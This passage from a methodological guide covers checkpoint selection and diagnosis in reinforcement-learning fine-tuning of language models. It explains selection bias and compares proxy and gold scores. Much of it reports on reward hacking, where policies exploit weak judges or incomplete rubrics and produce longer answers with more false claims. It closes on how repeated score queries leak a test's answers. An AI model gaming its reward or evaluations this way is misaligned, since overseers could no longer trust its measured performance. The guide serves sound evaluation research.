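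For every candidate checkpoint, the team records the step, the seed, the measured KL, the training configuration, the code version and a hash of each weight file. It computes the hashes before anyone scores the checkpoint, so nobody can later swap in a neighbouring one.

Researchers can easily report a checkpoint that no longer exists. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares ways of branching a model's solutions during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The researchers tested each policy every 20 steps and reported its best step, but the mathematics runs on two of the three main models saved no checkpoints. Those on the third, Qwen3-4B, saved one every 100 steps, but two of the four best results came at steps 620 and 660, so nobody could run an acceptance test on those weights.

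The record should also include runs that crashed, collapsed or never reached a level. The same paper does this well in one case, reporting that a run's responses collapsed in length within about 60 steps, apparently because the new method's extra requests disturbed the software generating the responses, and that the researchers then moved those requests elsewhere. Readers can therefore judge whether the repair gave the method an advantage. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, left out runs they had only partly evaluated, and they lacked complete records for 18 of the 81 runs in one analysis. Leaving out incomplete runs can be reasonable, but a registered experiment should list them with the reasons, because failures are often connected with the method.

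The team also has to test the exact weights it would release. Before release, developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, merge separately trained weights into it, or average several checkpoints. Each of these steps changes the weights and may change the model's answers, so the team should complete them before scoring each candidate. It should also record the system prompt and sampling settings that users will get.

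### Why the best score is too high

Suppose k checkpoints have the same true pass rate, and each measured score contains a random error with standard error s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that all k lie below z standard errors is Φ(z)ᵏ, where Φ(z) is the probability that one does. The largest error therefore averages mₖ standard errors, where

mₖ = ∫ z · kφ(z)Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

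and φ is the normal density. The calculation resembles the one for best-of-n sampling, with luck in place of the proxy reward.

If the team scores 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts each, and every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 50 per cent, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Because m₂₀ is 1.87, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 4.2 points better than it is, on average.

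The errors aren't independent if every checkpoint answers the same prompts. Suppose the 500 prompts happen to be easier than usual. All 20 scores will be too high, but this won't help any checkpoint beat the others. Only the part of the error peculiar to each checkpoint affects which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, that part has variance (1 − ρ)s², so

selection bias = mₖ s √(1 − ρ)

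A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias to 2.1 points.

| Equally good checkpoints | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if they correlate at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The team can estimate the correlation, ρ, from how often two checkpoints agree. At a 50 per cent pass rate, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the share of prompts that both checkpoints pass or both fail. A correlation of 0.75 therefore means the two checkpoints agree on 87.5 per cent of prompts. Checkpoints from the same run will probably agree more often than checkpoints from different seeds.

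Using the same prompts doesn't remove the error common to all 20 scores, so they could all still be 2 points too high. The team should also score the base policy on those prompts. Its score will share much of that error, so a checkpoint's lead over the base policy is more reliable than the checkpoint's score.

The formula gives the largest expected bias, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the k errors. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest, it wins without luck, and its score has almost no bias. The team doesn't know how much the checkpoints really differ, so it can't correct the winning score by subtracting 2.1 points and has to score the winner again on new prompts.

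Adding selection prompts reduces the bias faster than removing candidates. Quadrupling the prompts halves it, while cutting the candidates from 20 to 6 removes only about a third. The bias affects the winner's score but doesn't make the choice a bad one. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good, the team loses nothing by picking the one with the highest score. The bias does harm when the team reports that score as the result or uses it to accept the model.

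### How much of a winner's lead survives

Chang and colleagues measured this bias directly in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They used 75 completed runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They randomly split the test questions in half 200 times. For each split, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves.

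The winner beat the last checkpoint by an average of 1.33 percentage points on the half used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.34). Luck alone can produce a gain of about 1.33 points. For example, if 11 equally good checkpoints answer 660 questions with a 70 per cent pass rate and a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives a bias of 1.4 points.

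Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation questions avoids the inflated score, but it didn't yield better models than keeping the last checkpoint. Across 81 runs, with roughly 300 validation questions in each, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy scored 0.01 points below the last one on the test (interval −0.27 to 0.24). In the original 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a measure of how improbable the reference answers are under the model, scored 0.76 points below the last one.

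More validation questions helped a little. In 60 mathematics runs, selecting checkpoints by accuracy on only 32 questions gave a result 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, although that interval also included zero. Using the full set of about 300 questions raised the result by 0.32 points. Chang and colleagues then fixed the procedure before training 12 new models on commonsense questions. Even with 1,024 validation questions, the selected checkpoint was only 0.09 points ahead of the last one (interval −0.06 to 0.22).

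These results support considering the last checkpoint, but mainly for this kind of training. The learning rate fell steadily towards the end of each run, so late checkpoints were probably changing little. There was also no reward model to exploit, whereas a policy trained against a learned reward is most likely to be over-optimised at its last checkpoint.

### Comparing the rules

Suppose the illustrative team's checkpoints at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats have average pass rates of 55, 57, 60, 61, 59 and 52 per cent on the selection prompts, as judged by the gold reference. The base policy scores 50 per cent.

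| Rule | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 32 nats | Keeps any damage from late training |
| Fixed budget of 4 nats | 4 nats | Depends on a good guess before training |
| Best on the selection set | 8 nats | Its winning score is probably too high |
| Best on each benchmark | May differ for every benchmark | No single model has all the reported scores |
| Earliest within 2 points of the best | 4 nats | May give up a small real gain |

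The worst of these rules is to report the best checkpoint for each benchmark. A paper might report a mathematics score from step 200 and a coding score from step 400, even though users could not get both scores from one model.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* shows how much the choice of checkpoint affects reported results. The researchers trained 24 runs, using four branching methods on three models and two subjects, and reported each run at the single checkpoint with the best average over its benchmarks. Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark instead raised the averages by 0.52 points. These per-benchmark averages were also higher than those from reading all the runs in a group at the same fixed step, by 1.98 points for the two existing methods and 1.71 for the two new ones. By subtraction, the best single checkpoint scored about 1.3 points higher than the fixed step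 on average.

Some of those 1.3 points may be real improvement, but the researchers chose and reported checkpoints on the same benchmarks, so nobody can tell how much. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, since all four methods benefited from selection. One of the new methods led or tied for the lead in mathematics on every model under all three rules. Smaller differences depended on the rule. On OLMo-3-7B, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 in mathematics at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step. In coding on Qwen3-4B, an existing method took the lead at the fixed step.

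### Selection in reinforcement learning

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tested a rule for choosing a checkpoint without a validation set. Each checkpoint's score is the average training reward on the few per cent of questions from the previous 100 training steps on which the model was least certain. Uncertainty is measured by the probabilities the model gave its own answers. The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest score.

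The researchers trained three small models (up to about 1 billion parameters) on three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds each. Every run produced ten checkpoints. They compared the selected checkpoints for the three models on four tests, giving 12 comparisons for each training set. After training on GSM8K, choosing by validation reward did best or tied for best in 4 of the 12 comparisons, and the uncertainty rule did so in 6. After training on the harder DeepScaleR problems, validation reward did so in none and the uncertainty rule in 9.

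Validation reward looks worse when judged by number of wins than by average score. The table shows the reported accuracies averaged over the three models and four tests.

| Training problems | Validation reward | Last checkpoint | Uncertainty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| GSM-symbolic | 18.8 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation reward did clearly worse than taking the last checkpoint only on DeepScaleR. One likely reason for its poor results is that each validation set came from the same source as the training problems, while the four tests came from elsewhere. A selection set can identify the right checkpoint only for the kind of prompt it contains. The illustrative team draws its selection and acceptance prompts from the same pool, so this mismatch should affect it less.

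The uncertainty rule beat the last checkpoint by an average of 1.2 points, but this lead is less convincing because most of it came from two tests with problems. The rule led by 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 on AMC 2023, but by only 0.2 on the other two tests. Nguyen and colleagues had used MATH-500 to choose what percentage of uncertain questions the rule should count, so that test was no longer independent. AMC 2023 has only 50 problems, so a single score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 7 points.

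The rule also depends on the training reward. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If the reward comes from a learned model, the rule could favour the checkpoints that exploit that model most.

Park and colleagues planned their fixed selection rule carefully in other respects, but it has the same weakness. They saved a checkpoint after every training step and scored each one on the same 600 newly generated questions, after removing any that appeared in the training data. They chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, taking the later step if there was an exact tie. The judge that supplied the training reward also marked the answers to these questions. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors, the rule would have favoured the checkpoint that exploited them most successfully.

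The results on outside benchmarks don't include the winner's inflated score, but they vary between training runs. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in a single run and an average of 4.9 over three runs.

Park and colleagues broke ties in favour of the later checkpoint because it had had more training. A team worried about over-optimisation should instead choose the earlier of two checkpoints with equal gold scores, because it has had less opportunity to learn flaws that the selection prompts don't reveal.

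### Fixed budget or selection?

A fixed budget removes selection bias because the team doesn't choose among checkpoints, but the budget itself may be a bad one. On the illustrative reinforcement-learning curve used to set the KL levels, the gold gain peaks at 1.36 standard deviations and falls to 0.76 at 32 nats. A team that had committed to 32 nats would report an unbiased score for a model that had lost 44 per cent of the peak gain.

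Selection would probably do much better in this case. Suppose gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and errors at different levels correlate at 0.75. With 500 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.045. The team would rank 4 nats above 8 about one time in twenty, losing 0.05 in gold score, and would almost never choose 16 or 32. The winning score would be too high by at most 0.03 on average, and scoring the checkpoint again on the acceptance prompts would remove that bias. The 0.60 error from a bad budget would remain in the released model.

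The case for selection weakens if quality levels off instead of falling, as it apparently did in the runs that Chang and colleagues studied. Selection then uses prompts and grading time without bringing any improvement. The illustrative team would need 9,000 judgements to score 18 checkpoints on 500 prompts each. A fixed budget makes sense for a team that has run almost the same training before and knows where the gold score peaks, but this team hasn't, so it should use selection.

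The team registers a rule to choose the earliest level within 2 points of the best. This tolerance is slightly larger than the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, which is s√(2(1 − ρ)), or 1.6 points in the earlier example. The team averages the gold scores of the three seeds at each level, applies the tolerance to those averages, and takes the seed with the highest score at the chosen level. If seeds tie exactly, the team takes the one listed first in the plan. A level that only one run reached can't be chosen.

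Choosing the best seed is legitimate when the team wants one good model to release. To make a claim about the method, the team would have to score all three seeds at the chosen level on prompts it didn't use for selection.

Graders who labelled the training pairs or score the selection prompts should not take part in the acceptance test. The team sends one checkpoint to the custodian. If it fails, the team can't submit the runner-up on the same prompts, because the acceptance set would then become a second selection set.

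## Comparing proxy and gold scores to find out what optimisation did

The illustrative team's selection rule has picked a checkpoint at 4 nats. Before sending it to the custodian, the team compares proxy and gold scores at every registered level, using the 500 diagnostic prompts it has set aside. If the checkpoint fails, this comparison can show whether the reward model, the rubric or the amount of training caused the failure, which the custodian's decision to accept or reject won't show.

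### Running the comparison

The team works through five steps:

1. The base policy and all 18 checkpoints answer the same 500 prompts, with the system prompt and sampling settings that users will get. This produces 9,500 responses.
2. The frozen reward model scores every response.
3. Gold judges, who will take no part in the acceptance test, grade the same responses in random order without knowing which policy wrote them.
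4. For each prompt, the team subtracts the base policy's score from each checkpoint's score. It averages the differences at each level and keeps the three seeds apart, to see whether they agree.
5. Team members read the responses on which the two scores disagree most.

The proxy and gold scores are usually in different units. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the team can convert a proxy gain into a predicted win rate against the base policy. The team then measures the actual win rate by asking graders to choose between the two policies' answers. In this invented example, every response at a given level gains the same number of proxy points. With real data, the team would convert the gain for each pair of answers separately and then average the predicted win rates.

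| KL in nats | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain, in points | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Win rate the proxy predicts | 62% | 67% | 73% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| Win rate with graders | 60% | 64% | 68% | 69% | 66% | 56% |

At 32 nats the proxy predicts an almost certain win, but graders only slightly prefer the trained policy. With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the drop from 69 to 66 per cent in a single run, but not the drop to 56. In a real comparison of this kind, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from their training runs. The policies improved a lot, but the workers' preferences did not match the preference models' predictions.

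Averages over all prompts can hide opposite problems. When Bai and colleagues separated their prompts by type, they found that the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimised the policy for harmlessness and probably under-optimised it for helpfulness. The illustrative team should therefore draw a separate curve for each main type of prompt.

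### Reading the two curves

| Proxy | Gold | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is improving the answers, unless both scorers share a bias | Answers of equal length; a sample graded by people |
| Rises | Stalls | The policy is learning things that only the proxy rewards, or gains on some prompts cancel losses on others | Separate curves for each type of prompt |
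| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation | The level where the fall begins, and what changed in the answers there |
| Flat | Flat | Training had little effect, or the reward barely distinguishes between responses | The measured KL; the spread of rewards among responses to one prompt |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, and its examples cover most of this table. In one study, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. In another, training against a model that scores individual reasoning steps cut accuracy on school mathematics from 71 to 31 per cent. When researchers randomly reversed the rewards for half the questions, the reward carried no information and the policy learned nothing.

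*Better Call Reward* reports a stall that lasted about 15,000 reward calls. Over that period, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward hovered near zero. The correlation between the two also stayed close to zero, so the proxy gains were unrelated to true gains. This doesn't mean that the policy was getting worse, and the paper doesn't claim that it was.

Some curves change direction more than once. Gupta and Joshi describe a rebound, in which a policy tries to exploit the reward, fails, retreats and later succeeds. A team that compares the base policy with only one middle checkpoint might pick one from the retreat and find nothing wrong. This is a good reason to grade every registered checkpoint, including those the team does not plan to release.

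### Why the direction matters more than the gap

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* defines the signed gap between the two scores as

g(π) = proxy score of π − gold score of π

Rescaling either score changes the gap between them. If the proxy is always 0.3 too high, the gap is 0.3 for every policy, even though a constant offset doesn't affect training. Subtracting the base policy's gap removes this offset. In the base run of *Rubric Dropout*, the gap widened from 29 to 44 points, an increase of 15.

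The remaining change in the gap is ambiguous. If the proxy score rises 10 points and the gold score rises 6, the gap widens by 4. It also widens by 4 if the proxy score rises 1 point and the gold score falls 3, but the policy has got worse only in the second case. The paper therefore recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap.

A gold judge with a constant bias can still show whether quality is rising or falling. Suppose it gives each response a pass or a fail. Let p be the true pass rate, T the share of good responses that the judge passes, and F the share of bad responses that it passes by mistake. The judge's pass rate is

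q = F + (T − F)p

If T is 0.9 and F is 0.2, a true pass rate of 60 per cent appears as 62 per cent, and a true fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 3.5. The judge moves the curve up and flattens it, but the peak stays at the same checkpoint. Flattening can also widen the gap between proxy and gold scores while true performance is improving. If the proxy judge shows 90 per cent of any true gain and the gold judge shows 60 per cent, a true gain of 20 points widens the gap by 6 points.

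This protection fails if the judge's error rates change with the policy. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, writes the change in the judged pass rate between an old and a new version as

judged change = (T − F) × true change + ΔT × p + ΔF × (1 − p)

where T and F are the rates for the old version, ΔT and ΔF are the changes in those rates, and p is the new version's true pass rate. Suppose training lowers the true pass rate from 60 to 55 per cent but makes bad answers more convincing, so that F rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The true decline contributes −3.5 points and the new errors contribute 0.2 × 0.45, or 9 points. The judged pass rate rises by 5.5 points although the answers have got worse.

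Li measured how often judges' errors vary in this way. Three language models judged patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 software issues, with automated tests as the reference. Among failed patches for the same issue, the judges more often accepted those from stronger agents. The average rank correlation between this tendency and the agent's success rate was 0.82. The false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. After one change to both model settings and supporting software, test scores fell by 0.4 points, well within chance, but scores from two judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

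Li compared different agents rather than checkpoints from one training run, and the tests contain some errors. In the 20 planned comparisons, no judge confidently reported a decline as an improvement or the reverse. The judges' usual mistake was to report an improvement that the tests could not confirm. Still, over-optimisation directly pushes a policy to make bad answers look good, so judges' errors might well change more under it than they did in Li's comparisons.

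Correcting a judge with labels from the old version can make its comparisons less accurate. In Li's data, this raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for two models can even reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them, with high apparent confidence. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends collecting human labels for both versions. The illustrative team can let a panel of models grade all 9,500 responses, but people should also grade a random sample from the base policy and from every level.

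Without that sample, a policy might fool the gold judge as well as the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against small judges that reason before giving a verdict. One resulting policy scored 90.8 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, which a language model judges, compared with 89.2 for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Another policy scored 89.6 there but only 39.1 on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. The small model probably scored so highly on creative writing more because it had learned what judges reward than because it wrote well.

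### Controls that help to locate the fault

If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, something went wrong, but the scores don't identify the cause. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) makes this point about image generators that grade their own output. To find the cause, it compares runs with matching generator updates that differ only in whether the grader stays frozen or changes with the generator. The controls here should also change one thing at a time.

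The base policy provides the zero point for both curves. The team should draw a second set of base responses to the same prompts and grade them too. The difference between the two sets shows how much scores vary when the policy has not changed.

**Comparing the trained policy with best-of-n sampling** helps show whether a shortfall in gold score comes from the reward model or the training run. The team can apply best-of-n sampling to the base policy, using the same frozen reward model, and choose n so that the average proxy reward matches a checkpoint's. If the gold scores also match, the reward model is the likely cause of any shortfall. If the trained policy has a lower gold score, something about the reinforcement learning probably did extra damage.

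Another baseline is a run of equal length with random rewards, which shows how much training alone contributes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced the gains for Qwen models on a narrow set of training prompts, but found that random rewards on a broad set made the policy's outputs much more random. It suggests that such gains require both narrow prompts and a base model already strongly inclined towards the subject. A team training a mathematics model should therefore include a random-reward run. The illustrative team can probably do without one because its prompts are varied.

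**Length-matched responses** show whether a gain comes from longer answers. The team can sample several answers per prompt from each policy and compare pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10 per cent. If the trained policy's answers are three times as long, few pairs will match, so the team can instead tell the base policy to write longer answers. A gain that disappears after matching may still be real, because some questions need long answers, but a one-line instruction could have produced it without training.

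The team should also test the judges for length bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to responses and measured how strongly it biased each judge. The bias was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax, one of the stronger judges. MiniMax still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, so the team should present each pair in both orders.

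**A second reward model** can reveal errors peculiar to the first, as in the split-half experiment by Bai and colleagues. This check works much better if the two models have different pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used one reward model to pick the best of several summaries and other reward models to score the winners. Models that started from the same pretrained weights as the first overrated those summaries, while models from separate pretraining runs scored them significantly lower. The illustrative team should therefore build its second model from a different base model, even if it uses the same labels.

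### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

The most detailed published diagnosis of this kind is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They distinguish two faults. In verifier failure, the training judge credits a response for a criterion it doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

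To isolate verifier failure, the experiment changed only the judge and kept the prompts, responses, rubrics and scoring formula the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different companies, supplied the gold scores and was not used in training.

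They first compared possible training judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each subject. The table shows wrong credits as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credits, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
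| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the strong training judge and GPT-4o mini as the weak one. The weak judge was a realistic choice because it is commonly used for its low cost and it agreed with the panel on most criteria.

They then graded responses to 300 test prompts in each subject every 25 training steps. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint:

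exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the illustrative team's judge newly credits four criteria on various prompts: factual accuracy (weight 5), answering every part (2), useful detail (1) and tone (2). All three panel judges reject the credits for answering every part and for detail, and two of the three reject the credit for tone. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is (2 + 1)/10, or 30 per cent. Counting majority rejections would make it 50 per cent.

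Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end of the medical run, the panel considered about two-thirds of what the judge was newly rewarding to be wrong. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Under the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

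The exploitation rate counts only new credits, so it can react sooner to what the policy has just learned than an average over all credits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the simpler alternative, the share of all accepted responses that are wrong. But the exploitation rate could rise without any new exploitation. Judges and policies both vary from one sample to the next, so some new credits are only noise, and noise makes up a larger share of them once real learning slows. A team can check for this by calculating the rate between two sets of responses from the same checkpoint. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole rise under the weak judge, because the training reward was still going up.

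Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if all three panel judges reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are always right, but all three judges can be mistaken about the same credit.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of the 53,447 wrong credits, the response met only some of the requirements in a criterion that had several. In 35 per cent, the judge assumed something the response never stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training. A team could prevent some of the errors on criteria with several requirements by splitting those criteria before freezing the rubric.

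An outside test on 1,000 questions from the medical benchmark HealthBench supported the diagnosis. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 per cent to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25 per cent of the gain, but the loss calculated from its published scores is 19 per cent. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 per cent at step 350 and finished at 31.6. Each setting had only one training run, so these results can't show how much the curves vary between seeds.

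### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric C into the policy's instructions, have it write ten responses y to each prompt x, and calculate

Δ = average per token of [ln π(y | x) − ln π(y | x, C)]

This is the self-internalization gap, which measures how much less likely the policy is to write those responses without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like the answers it writes with the rubric.

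The rubric-guided answers are a good target. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained policy's answers 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the policy's no-rubric score above 0.38.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 per cent below its best for any of the three policy sizes. Stopping at the highest training reward would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below.

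High correlations are easier to get when both series mostly rise over time, so the matching peaks are better evidence. But a team using the gap to decide when to stop a run would have to train past the peak before recognising it, and would need a registered rule for how large a decline counts. The gap also measures closeness to the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

### When the rubric is at fault

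This limitation mattered in the medical run with the strong judge. The gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, which would normally suggest that the policy was still improving. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare that checkpoint's answers with the base policy's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the base policy on 78.4 per cent.

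The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The composition of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters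 and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues offer the rubrics' composition only as a plausible explanation, because they did not test it by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

The rubric-free judges weren't given neutral instructions either. They were told to score conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. In effect, they had a different rubric, which penalised exactly what the trained policy had learned to do. The result therefore shows that two reasonable standards disagree sharply, but people would have to compare the answers to determine which standard is closer to what users want. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, where more of the rubric weight concerns avoiding faults. The rubric-free judges preferred the base policy there on 57 per cent of the 718 prompts for which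 both kinds of judging gave a clear majority.

Training on rubrics doesn't always end this way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on creative writing and had three professional annotators each compare 500 of its outputs with the base model's, in random order. They preferred the trained model's output 70.5 per cent of the time. The subject, rubrics and training method all differ from those of Mahmoud and colleagues, so comparing the two studies doesn't show why their results differ, only that a team can't assume either outcome.

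### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues rated the candidate judges by their agreement with the same panel they later used as the reference. A judge that agrees with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria will give fewer credits that the panel rejects than one that agrees less often, so part of the difference between the strong and weak runs follows from how the judges were rated. If the panel and the strong judge also share an error, such as crediting confident but false medical claims, that error raises the judge's agreement score before training and hides any exploitation of it afterwards.

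Mahmoud and colleagues compared every judge with experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, which gives some idea of how serious this is. They used macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The panel members were about as accurate as the strong judge they were supposed to check, so some of the 15 to 21 per cent of credits that the panel rejected in the strong run may have been correct. The comparison used different rubrics, and its answers came from older GPT-4 models, so it is only indirect evidence about the answers in the experiment.

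The rise from 39 to 65 per cent is harder to attribute to the choice of panel. The agreement scores came from the untrained policy's answers, so they might explain a high starting rate but not an increase of 26 points during training. The decline on HealthBench after step 200 is further evidence against that explanation, because HealthBench used a different grader and rubrics written by physicians. There is therefore good evidence that the weak judge became less reliable as training went on, but weaker evidence of exactly how unreliable either judge was.

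Judge models from three companies are likely to provide fewer than three independent votes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provided only about two, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Three judges with equally correlated errors would provide about 1.6.

A team can avoid the circularity by choosing its training judge with human labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) does this by comparing each judge's verdict on each criterion with a human's. If human labels are too expensive, the team can use one panel to choose the training judge and a different panel for diagnosis, although both panels may still make the same errors.

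### What a diagnosis may decide

The team can let a diagnostic result stop a run if the plan specifies the measure, threshold and action beforehand. For example, they might stop training if the exploitation rate exceeds 50 per cent at two consecutive registered levels. They could also register a rule to withhold the chosen checkpoint if graders prefer the base policy on the diagnostic prompts. Withholding a checkpoint can't cause a bad model to pass, and it keeps the acceptance set sealed for a better candidate.

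Anything else the team learns should go into a new experiment. Suppose it finds that answers at 8 nats are too long and that the reward model favours length. It can collect new labels, train and freeze a better reward model, write a new plan and start again from the base policy. The team is welcome to read the diagnostic responses closely for this purpose, because they are meant for finding faults.

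If the team instead adds a length penalty, continues the same run and grades the same 500 prompts again, it is using the gold scores for tuning rather than diagnosis. The policy never trains on those prompts, but the team keeps the changes that raise the gold score and drops those that don't. If it tries six changes that do nothing, the best-scoring one will still look helpful because of selection bias. The team will also tend to keep changes that the gold judge's biases favour, so the proxy and gold curves may converge even if the answers don't improve.

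If the team switches to the 2-nat checkpoint because its diagnostic scores look better, it has used the diagnostic set for selection, perhaps without noticing. The sealed acceptance prompts can still test that checkpoint fairly, but its diagnostic scores are no longer unbiased. The team should record the switch as a departure from the plan and set aside fresh diagnostic prompts for the next experiment. It can then use the old 500 prompts and their graded responses to help train the next reward model.

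## What happens when a test suite is tuned against

A team can overfit to a test without training on any of its prompts. If the team grades the same diagnostic prompts after every change to the reward and uses each score to guide the next change, some of the changes that raise the score will help only on those prompts. Researchers call this practice adaptive reuse. The amount of overfitting depends on the size of the test, how often people consult it and how much each result reveals.

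### How total scores can give away the answers

In an extreme case, total scores alone can leak enough about a test's answers to raise a score far above chance. A test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its owner reveals only each submission's total score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers, each of which scores close to 50 per cent. They reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50 per cent, after which a list gives the right answer to any particular question about 51.3 per cent of the time. They then submit the majority answer to each question across all the lists. This scores 79 per cent, although the submitter would still score 50 per cent on new questions.

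| Lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

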